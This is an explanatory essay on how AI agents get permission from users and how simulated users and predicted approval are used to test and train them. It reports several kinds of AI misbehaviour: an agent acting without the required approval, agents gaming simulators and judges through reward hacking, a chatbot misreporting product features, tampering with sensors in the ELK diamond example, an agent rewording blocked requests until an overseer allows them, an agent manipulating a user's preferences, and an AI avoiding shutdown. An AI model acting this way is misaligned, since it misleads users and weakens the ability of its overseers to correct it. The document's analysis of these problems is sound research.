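Consumer agents use automated review for routine actions but always send a few kinds of action, most clearly purchases, to the user. Muse needs a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). OpenAI's Dots pay through a digital wallet that hides the card details from them. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out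 ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

Asking about every purchase makes sense while purchases are few and mistakes are expensive. A fingerprint is good evidence that Ruth, rather than someone who has picked up her phone, approved a payment, but it doesn't show that she read the details. If her assistant started buying several things a day, she would probably start approving these requests by habit too, and a $3 bus ticket would take as much of her attention as a $300 flight. OpenAI expects users to delegate more purchases over time.

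For other actions, Muse's overseer, Sentinel, applies the permissions the user has set. Users can let Muse read from a service but not change anything there, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives told reporters that too many prompts lead people to approve by reflex, so Muse does not ask again before lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and keeps a full record of its actions. A permission limited to a single buyer might have led Muse to ask Matt Robb again before it arranged the visit to his home.

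ChatGPT has coarser settings for connected apps. The user can let it read data, take low-risk actions or take any action without asking. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, actions such as sending a message, deleting a file or changing who can see a document may need further review, and ChatGPT may refuse some requests instead of showing a prompt.

xAI gives users more say in how the reviewer decides. Users of its agent Grok Bot can write their own instructions for the automatic reviewer, such as "Ask first before sending any external email". xAI's *Use Grok Bot* recommends a short, narrow rule for each action and warns against broad ones, because websites and tools change. Narrow rules should avoid some of the trouble that Yan's participants had with four wide categories. But they take more effort to write, and each "ask first" rule still leaves the decision to a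 person who may be tired when the prompt arrives.

### What users can see and change

Michael and Roesner examined how much control such settings give users by testing five commercial agents in May and June 2026, before Muse and Dots came out. In the Claude chatbot, they set a connected email tool to "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes used it without asking. In one case, it created a draft email and, when asked why, said it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to prevent this was to withdraw Claude's access to the tool. A user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked, even though a draft does little harm and the inference may well have been correct.

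Automated approval was more visible in Codex, where Auto-review was a setting that was off by default, but it applied to every tool in a session or to none. In ChatGPT, the need for approval could depend on how the agent reached a service. Ordinary chat mode needed explicit approval for actions in connected services, while agent mode, which controlled a separate web browser, opened Gmail without asking.

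Of the 21 research proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey, twelve try to save users effort, eleven define permissions in a formal language that software can check, and twelve enforce permissions without relying on an AI model's judgement, but none does all three. Five predict what to permit from the current request and its context, much as auto mode does. Only one, Wu and colleagues' system, predicts a person's decisions from that person's earlier choices.

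## Testing and training agents against a simulated person

Developers also need to know how an agent behaves with people before they sell it. Testing with people is slow and expensive, so many developers test or train the agent with a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a user. A simulated user usually plays an invented person through a whole conversation, while a permission predictor estimates one real person's answers. Both replace a person's answers with a model's, so an agent that does well with the model can still do badly with the person.

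### How a simulated user works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of agents against a simulated person. It has 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline.

1. A language model receives instructions that the agent can't see. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money. The instructions add that she is in debt, sad and very brief.
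2. The agent talks to her, looks up her orders and tries to follow the shop's written rules.
3. When she ends the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct final state. It also checks that the agent told her the necessary facts, which here are two amounts of money.

Since nobody has to judge the conversation, developers can repeat a task as often as they like. GPT-4o, one of the best agents at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was only about 25%.

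The score can miss an agent's failure to ask for permission, which matters for oversight. The shop's rules require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a return, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could make the right return without asking and still get full marks. A developer who wanted to know whether Ruth's assistant asks for permission would have to score that separately.

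In later tests, the simulated user does more. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, in which the user can also take actions, as a customer does when following instructions from technical support. Simulated users with emotions are still uncommon. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds them, and lists only two of eleven earlier benchmarks as having them.

### Replacing the simulator with real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people playing the customers, and again with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every run, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

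The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. A person might open by asking for help with a return, while a simulator would also give a name, an email address, an order number and a date. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, while many simulators politely suggested trying something else. The agent therefore had less practice with vague or irritated customers.

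More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into a score from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulators can also serve as judges. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it gave higher ratings than they did for how human the agent seemed and for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

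τ-bench's automatic score often disagreed with people too. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that it failed to be successful, and 33% of those it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this reflects faults in the benchmark, which recognises only one correct outcome. But some of it may be the participants' mistake, because a customer sees the conversation and not the database.

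In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulators represent some people better than others. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulator. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulator to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, so a developer could raise an agent's score by about nine points just by switching simulators.

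They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do them. Difficulty was the agent's success rate over five runs with a simulated user, from 0% to 100%. American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulator's average of 50%, but large errors in both directions had largely offset each other. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. The first difference is probably exaggerated, because tasks selected for five failures in a row would tend to look easier on a second attempt, but that doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

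The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34, starting with the group that the simulator matched best. The gap is the difference between the success rates with people and with the simulator, averaged across difficulty levels.

| Participants | Average gap from the simulator, in points | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
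| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the American dialects was. Across all ages, the gap between simulated and real users was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded with 52.1% of the first group and 33.4% of the second, although the second group had only 22 people. A company that tested only with simulated users would not find out that its agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse.

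Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds. For an assistant like Ruth's, those people should include some who give vague instructions and some who lose patience, since an agent that has dealt only with helpful customers may never have needed to ask a question.

### Why training finds the predictor's mistakes

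A simulator's errors do more damage in training than in testing, where they produce a misleading score. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things and repeats what earns a high score, so the simulator's errors change what the agent does. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) surveys systems that train agents on simulated users, in tasks such as travel planning and persuasion. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators often agree with an agent's errors. An agent in training can exploit this by learning to win the simulator's approval without doing the task.

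This can happen even with a good predictor. Suppose Ruth's assistant writes several drafts of an email to a client and sends the one her predictor scores highest. For 99 drafts in 100, the predictor gives the exact chance that she would approve, and these chances are spread evenly between 50% and 95%. The other 1 in 100 contains the phrase "as Ruth asked". Ruth has approved many emails with that phrase because she really had asked for them, so the predictor gives any such draft a 99% chance. This time she made no such request, and the chance that she would approve is only 10%.

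| Drafts compared | Chance that the chosen draft has the phrase | Predicted approval | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 73% | 72% |
| 10 | 10% | 92% | 83% |
| 100 | 63% | 97% | 41% |
| 500 | 99% | 99% | 11% |

On random drafts, the predictor is off by less than one point on average, so a developer who tested it on them would think it nearly perfect. Using it to choose the best of ten drafts helps Ruth, but using it to choose the best of 100 is worse for her than not choosing at all, even though the predicted approval keeps rising. Reinforcement learning is a much longer search, and an agent trained on this predictor would learn to put the phrase in every email.

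An agent also searches this way, without any training, when it rewords a blocked request until the overseer allows it. Claude Code's auto mode limits such searches by pausing after repeated blocks.

Not every error is so harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the mildest case, in which the predicted score is the true value plus unrelated random noise. If both follow a bell curve with an average of zero, then

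expected true value = predicted score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of noise).

When the two variances are equal, half of any predicted improvement is real, so a higher predicted score is still better. Ruth's results get worse because her predictor's errors are rare and very large, and a long search is likely to find one.

### Experiments with reward models

This problem appeared early in research on reward models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, a model learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to maximise the model's score. This worked well while new comparisons kept arriving. In one variation, the model learned only from comparisons collected at the start. One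 agent trained this way to play Pong, a simple tennis game, learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward models from successful training runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents didn't do significantly better in any of the nine games, even though they had a finished reward model from the start. In three games they did much worse, because they found loopholes that raised the predicted score while the real score collapsed. Lasting exploitation appeared only with frozen models. When a model kept receiving new comparisons, these included clips of the agent using a loophole, and the model learned to score those clips lower.

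Most of the comparisons in that experiment came from a program that knew the real game score. Gao and colleagues also avoided the cost of human labels, by having one large reward model play the part of the human. Smaller models learned to predict its preferences, and the team then optimised against them, either by choosing the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning. The large model's score first rose and then fell. For the best of *n*, the gain followed

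gain = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the predictor. The gain is greatest at *d* = α/2β. At twice that distance, it has disappeared.

Better predictors allow more optimisation, but the returns are poor. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far to go with a given amount of data. Let *M* be the number of comparisons that the predictor learned from, and let *K* be the limit on how far the agent may move, which corresponds to *d*² in the formula above. They prove that, in a simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

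√min(log *M*, *K*).

Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation adds nothing and risks harm. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which again used a large model in place of the human. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. Ruth will never give her assistant a million answers, so her data can support only modest optimisation.

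### When the predictor is right and the person is wrong

In all these cases, the predictor was wrong about the person or the model simulating the person, and more answers could correct it. More answers would not help if the predictor understood Ruth correctly but she was mistaken about what had happened.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond. The AI considers many plans, predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each one, and carries out the plan whose footage people would rate best. People judge by the footage because some plans are too complicated for them to follow. One plan might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a recording of the diamond still in place. People would rate that footage highly, so a perfect predictor of their ratings would give it a high score.

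The AI must in some sense have information about the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose training another model, the reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal calculations. They would train it on simple cases, where people can be sure of the right answer, and hope that it stays accurate in the hard ones. But training could produce either a direct translator, which puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares the two reporters' answers when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

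| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | The diamond | Yes | No |

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly, so correctly labelled training examples don't favour either one. If the examples contain any human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because only it reproduces those mistakes.

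A model that predicts Ruth's answers is a human simulator by design. Suppose her assistant misses the deadline for claiming a refund, but her app shows "refund claimed". Ruth is satisfied, as the model predicted. Checking more cases like this would not reveal the problem, because her answers would still match the predictions. If a developer trains the assistant on her predicted approval, the assistant gets the same reward for changing the message as for claiming the refund, and changing the message is easier.

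More cameras or more complete records make deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them alone, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every sensor. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to train a direct translator and received 197 proposals. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator gives the same answer in both rows of the table. But a reporter could earn that reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the footage. The Center describes a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals. It accepts any plausible way for a method to fail as a counterexample, even an unlikely one, so some of the proposals might still work in practice.

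### Asking for feedback after the outcome

A simpler reason people are often wrong is that they give their rating before they know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. Only the chatbot could see the features of three products. The customer asked about them, bought one or none, and rated the service. A rating at that point depends on how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out, so the chatbot can raise it by encouraging false hopes.

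Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering whether the new television has the resolution they needed, and the customer then gives a rating. The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot claimed, or the chatbot could improve its rating by distorting the outcome as well.

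Liang and colleagues trained one set of chatbots on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the outcome, with a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer. They also scored how well each outcome served the customer: −1 for a product that failed to meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable one. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose but this score fell. When a customer wanted an 8K screen, which none of the products had, one of these chatbots said that two of them did, while the chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome correctly said that none did.

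They then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other, choosing from set questions about the products. The participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
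| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so even a perfect predictor of them could not have shown which chatbot was serving people better.

The study shows that people were better off with the chatbot trained on hindsight. But a language model supplied all the ratings used in training, so the study doesn't show that real people's immediate ratings would have made a chatbot equally misleading. The models were also small, and each purchase had one simple consequence that appeared at once. Ruth's assistant could often use real outcomes instead of simulated ones, such as by asking her about the refund once it should have reached her bank account. That wouldn't help with an email that loses her a client a year later, or in the vault, where the camera would keep showing the diamond.

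### Three defences and their limits

Fresh answers from the person are the best-supported defence against a predictor that is wrong about them, but those answers have to be about what the agent does after optimisation. In the drafts example, suppose the assistant compares 100 drafts each time and Ruth checks three of the emails it chooses. There is a 92% chance that she refuses at least one containing "as Ruth asked". If she instead checked three random drafts before the assistant chose, the chance would be about 3%. Collecting answers takes time, however. Ibarz and colleagues used up to 6,800 comparisons per game, which would take Ruth about 15 hours at eight seconds each. A developer would therefore have to collect most of the answers from other people and use hers to correct the result.

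Limiting optimisation requires nothing from her. In the example, an assistant that compares ten drafts gets most of the benefit and avoids most of the harm. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the predicted score keeps rising after the real one starts to fall. Gao and colleagues found that a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. A developer would still need some real answers to choose the stopping point.

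A developer can also train the agent on one predictor and check it with another. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a model trained to continue conversations as a person would, with a small language model as the judge. The model learned to exploit the judge by writing very long replies, repeating earlier lines, and putting several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters stopped some of these tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model not used in the training. This evidence is informal and doesn't show whether the second judge was harder to exploit because it was separate or because it was more capable.

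A separate checking predictor also becomes less reliable as a check the more it is used to choose between versions of an assistant. If a developer builds twenty versions and releases the one that this predictor scores highest, the choice favours versions that benefit from its errors too. Two predictors that learned from the same answers are also likely to share mistakes, including any that Ruth made in those answers because the assistant had misled her.

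When a developer can check objectively whether the agent succeeded, it is safer to leave predicted approval out of the reward. *LOGIGEN* (2026) does this in more than 20,000 training tasks. A simulated user makes the requests, but the agent's reward depends on whether the database ends up in the right state, with a penalty for each attempt to break a rule. Flattering the simulated user therefore does not increase the agent's reward. A developer could treat Ruth's refund the same way, by checking whether the money arrived. Her email to a client has no single correct version, so the developer still needs her judgement of it or a prediction of that judgement.

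## Predicted answers and what a person values

Even if Ruth's predictor always gave the answer she would give, the assistant could still serve her badly. Her answers may not reflect what she values, and working with the assistant may change them. Knowing that she would agree is also different from having her agreement.

### A correct prediction of the wrong answer

One of Ruth's clients, who has paid late for years, asks for another 60 days, and the assistant proposes to agree. The predictor correctly answers "yes", since Ruth has granted every such request. She has come to regard waiting for money as part of working for herself. She isn't tired, and nobody has misled her the way the app did over the refund. Yet this client's delays often leave her overdrawn, she believes clients should pay on time, and she would tell a friend in her position to refuse.

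Philosophers call a preference like this adaptive, because the person has learned to want no more than she expects to get. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives adaptive preferences as one reason an AI should not simply follow the preferences people reveal through their behaviour. People also want things that harm them, for example because of addiction, and some want to control or hurt others.

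Gabriel's six targets for alignment don't all lead to the same answer for the client. Suppose Ruth has told her assistant to "keep clients happy".

| Target | The agent does | The client's request |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Ruth tells it to do | Agree, and perhaps offer a discount too |
| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Agree if the request is reasonable, which is unclear |
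| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Agree, as she always has |
| Informed (or ideal) preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Refuse, if it turns out that the client pays everyone else on time |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Refuse, because the delay puts her in debt |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Refuse, unless the client is in real difficulty |

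Gabriel finds a weakness in each of the first five. An AI that follows instructions literally can give people exactly what they ask for with bad results, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. A person who is fully informed and reasons well can still want almost anything, including to hurt themselves. And stealing may be in someone's interest but still be wrong.

He prefers to align AI with moral principles, partly because a principle can combine several of the other targets. For example, a principle could require the AI to follow a person's directions unless this would harm someone else. This leaves open who chooses the principles. He also points out that, in practice, an AI can only align with people's beliefs about value.

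Ruth's beliefs conflict with her answer. She would say yes if the assistant asked her whether to give the client 60 days, but she would say to refuse if it asked what a friend should do about the same client. A perfect predictor could supply both answers, but it couldn't determine which one the assistant should act on.

### Following the person or a model of the person

Now suppose the assistant also has a model of Ruth's considered judgement. According to this model, she would want to send the client a firm demand for payment. The assistant drafts one, and Ruth says not to send it.

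Tallinn and Ngo propose a principle of deference, under which the assistant should obey instructions not to act. The principle doesn't extend to instructions to act, because they think an AI should sometimes refuse those, especially when the action is illegal or unethical. They also accept that an AI built this way won't stop its user from making a series of bad choices.

The best argument for deference is that without it, people lose the means of correcting the AI. If the assistant follows a model of Ruth's judgement over what she says, she no longer decides what it should aim for. When the model is wrong and she objects, the assistant can treat her objection as another mistake. It might also hide information from her so she can't interfere. Obeying a mistaken refusal also usually does less damage than overriding a sound one, because Ruth can still send the demand tomorrow but can't take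 it back once it's sent. And an explicit refusal marks a clear boundary, which Tallinn and Ngo want in place before AI systems drift into full autonomy.

The case for following idealised preferences starts from the fact that people give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers and acts on the person's underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. Ruth might later be glad that the assistant had ignored her, just as most people have at some time been grateful to a friend who ignored them.

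However, Milli and colleagues also found that the robot's performance suffers when it has the wrong model of what the person cares about or of how rational the person is. They suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey, but err on the side of obedience. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the model. Suppose Ruth's explicit refusals match her considered judgement 95% of the time, the model predicts that judgement correctly 97% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they conflict, the chance that the model is right is

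(0.05 × 0.97) / (0.05 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 63%.

If the model's accuracy is really 94%, the chance falls to 45%, and Ruth is more likely to be right than the model. To tell 94% from 97%, a developer would need a few hundred of her considered judgements, and each might take her an hour. Until someone collects them, nobody will know whether the model is accurate enough to justify overriding her.

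A perfect model would remove this objection, but also a popular reason for an AI to defer to people. Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley hoped that an AI unsure of what people want would let them correct it, because their objections would help it learn what they want. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that this reason disappears once the AI has learned all it can from observing people. An AI that foresees this may even have a reason to avoid being switched off before then. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute for general readers. A perfect predictor of Ruth has already reached that stage, because it could predict her refusal before she gave it. The assistant's developer would have to make obedience a separate rule, since it wouldn't follow from the assistant's uncertainty.

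Charlie Steiner made a similar point in the comments on *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight*, a post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues which argues that people will have to keep confirming that AI systems act in line with human values. Steiner replied that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a capable AI could predict its verdict, and the committee would not need to meet if the prediction were accurate. He also doubted that better conditions would make people's judgements reliable, because their conclusions depend on chance factors such as what they have read and how someone framed the argument. He would rather have an AI learn a notion of human values that is robust to this inconsistency.

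Bridgers answered that people would still have to check whether the AI's predictions were accurate, and keep checking as their values changed. She was wary of "AI paternalism", in which designers assume that the AI knows best and ignore human disagreement, though she said it might be appropriate for safety in some settings. Her answer is strong in practice, because nobody can yet certify that a model accurately predicts what a person would conclude after long reflection. But it doesn't address Steiner's hypothetical case, in which the prediction is accurate. The remaining reason to obey Ruth then is that the decision about her client belongs to her.

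### When the agent changes the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Deferring to Alice can't settle the conflict, because she gave both instructions. In a second version, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It soothes her worries about her health, because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well, and she ends up eating badly but sincerely content.

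Most training methods assume a single, fixed reward function *R* that scores each action. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions *R*(θ), where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so a recommendation is scored with the person's current reward function but may also change the function used to score the next one.

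Their simplest example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them and scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one +100. Over *T* steps, an AI that keeps showing them earns

−100 + 100(*T* − 1) = 100(*T* − 2),

which is positive from the third step onwards. An AI that maximises Bob's approval at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind and a change that can't be undone. If the average score after the change can be higher than any the AI could achieve without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

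The same could happen with permissions. Suppose Ruth's assistant sends her a cheerful summary every evening, and over a year she becomes more trusting. In the first month she would have refused to let it read her bank records, but by the end of the year she would agree. The predictor gave the correct answer both times. If the developer rewarded the assistant for approved actions, the assistant had an incentive to make her more trusting. Retraining the predictor on her recent answers would then make the system follow a change it had caused, although such retraining makes sense when a person has changed her own mind.

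Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation should count, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so influence is even more rewarding |
| The person at the start | Locks in early preferences and may make the later person miserable |
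| The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people to develop further, and may still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, with the AI barred from altering how they develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
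| Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | May allow only inaction |

The approach in the third row can fail, even though an AI that serves the original Ruth seems to have no reason to change her. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, but would hate it if he became one. An AI that serves his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him writing poetry, although by then he would want to stop.

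An AI that can affect a person can therefore change what that person would approve. Someone has to decide which version of the person counts, and predicting any one version more accurately won't settle that. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends who change, even without a theory of how to do it. Ruth's developer could at least keep the answers she gave before she started using the assistant, and show her how much her answers have changed since.

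### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to using preferences as the target of alignment, even when nobody is influencing those preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a preference records only that one option ranks above another. Suppose Ruth and her sister both refuse to let an assistant read their bank records. Ruth wants to keep her payments private, while her sister distrusts the company that runs the assistant. If a different company offers the same service, her sister may agree, but Ruth will still refuse. A model that had learned only their refusals could not tell the sisters apart.

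A person may also prefer neither of two options without finding them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between a democratic country, where they risk severe poverty, and a prosperous one without political freedom. Philosophers test for this kind of case by slightly improving one option. If the person found the two countries equally good, an extra $100 a year in one would decide the choice, but it probably wouldn't. An app that requires a "yes" or "no" would still get an answer, and a perfect predictor would predict it, although the answer would reflect little more than the requirement to choose. In such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better.

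They propose aligning AI with standards for its role. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, which includes admitting uncertainty about what the person wants and letting their values develop without manipulating them. They accept preference learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost. Most of Ruth's four hundred daily actions are of this kind. The proposal is less clear about hard cases. They write that a good assistant understands that a person's values can take priority over immediate requests. That could justify sending the demand to the late-paying client, even though the principle of deference forbids sending it.

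Preferences can be the best available evidence of what a person values even if they are the wrong target. Any account of Ruth's values has to be tested against something, and her choices and answers are most of what a developer can observe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely agree. They describe expressed preferences as information about what people really care about, and they would give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as the criteria a person uses in choosing that are not just means to something else. Under this definition, researchers can ask people about choices they made according to their values and study how those values affected the choices.

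Ruth's assistant could likewise ask for her reason after some refusals. An answer such as "I don't want anyone to see who I pay" would have distinguished her from her sister at once. But stated reasons need to be checked against choices, because in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people's written instructions predicted their decisions slightly less well than their past choices did. The critique is a good reason for developers to stop treating a predicted answer as the goal, but not to collect fewer real answers.

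### Prediction in place of consent

Some patients can't say what they want, so doctors and philosophers have argued for years about acting on a predicted answer. In many countries, a relative must then make the decision the patient would have made, which is called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. A perfect predictor would answer the factual question but wouldn't establish the moral claim.

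A systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* found that relatives were wrong in about a third of cases when predicting what an incapacitated patient would want. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* reports that many relatives also find the task very distressing, and that there is often no medically best option to fall back on. Written instructions would help, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave none, and that those who do often fail to foresee the situation they end up in.

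*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts the history of the patient preference predictor, a statistical model that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Large surveys would record people's characteristics, such as age, education and religion, and the treatments they would want in various situations. The model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that this threatens patients' autonomy, because decisions about their treatment should reflect their own values rather than those of a demographic group.

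Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, answer with a personalised version, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data, such as social media posts. This meets part of the objection, since the evidence now comes from the patient. But a person's posts may contain little about ventilators or feeding tubes, and the model would then have to rely on what it had learned from other people. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalised version as well and proposes a different AI tool. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues for using digital tools to help people make choices instead of inferring what they would have chosen.

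The comparison with relatives is the best argument for such a predictor. If somebody has to guess, a better guess helps and may spare a family some anguish. That argument mostly doesn't apply to Ruth, because the assistant can ask her.

Consent also has effects that a correct guess doesn't. Suppose a friend takes Ruth's car for the afternoon because he is sure she would have lent it. Even if he is right and she doesn't mind, he has deprived her of the chance to refuse, set a condition or change her mind, and he alone is responsible for taking the car. The same applies to an assistant that acts on a predicted "yes".

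Ruth's situation is closer to the medical case when she is on a long flight and a decision can't wait. If her hotel will cancel her room unless someone confirms it within the hour, acting on a good prediction is better than doing nothing. She could also agree in advance to let the predictor decide certain matters, such as invoices under $50. The assistant's authority would come from that agreement and last only until she withdrew it. The prediction would help the assistant use this authority well, but wouldn't give it authority over her bank records.

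### Trusting an agent one helped to design

Agreeing in advance makes sense only if Ruth knows how well the predictor represents her. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to design agents that would represent them in household energy decisions. Fell suggests that people who help build such a system may judge it too kindly.

1. Each person answered a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model turned the answers into a written description of them.
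2. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description and compared the agent's answers with their own in three test scenarios. If an answer was far off, Fell updated the description and ran the test again.
3. Later, the person and the agent separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But in the new scenarios, some agents always took the same side as their person and others almost never did. The agents resembled one another more than the people did. The agents never chose "neither", although people sometimes did. One scenario proposed slowing electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person against.

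The participants never saw this comparison. They had seen a few tests, most of which came out well after corrections. Fell suggests that they also liked what they had helped to make, took general statements to be about them personally, and enjoyed answers that made them look good. One participant wanted to require people on a discounted energy tariff to use power at certain times. The agent's answer stressed how hard this would be for struggling households, and the participant said it had "cleverly captured everything that I would want".

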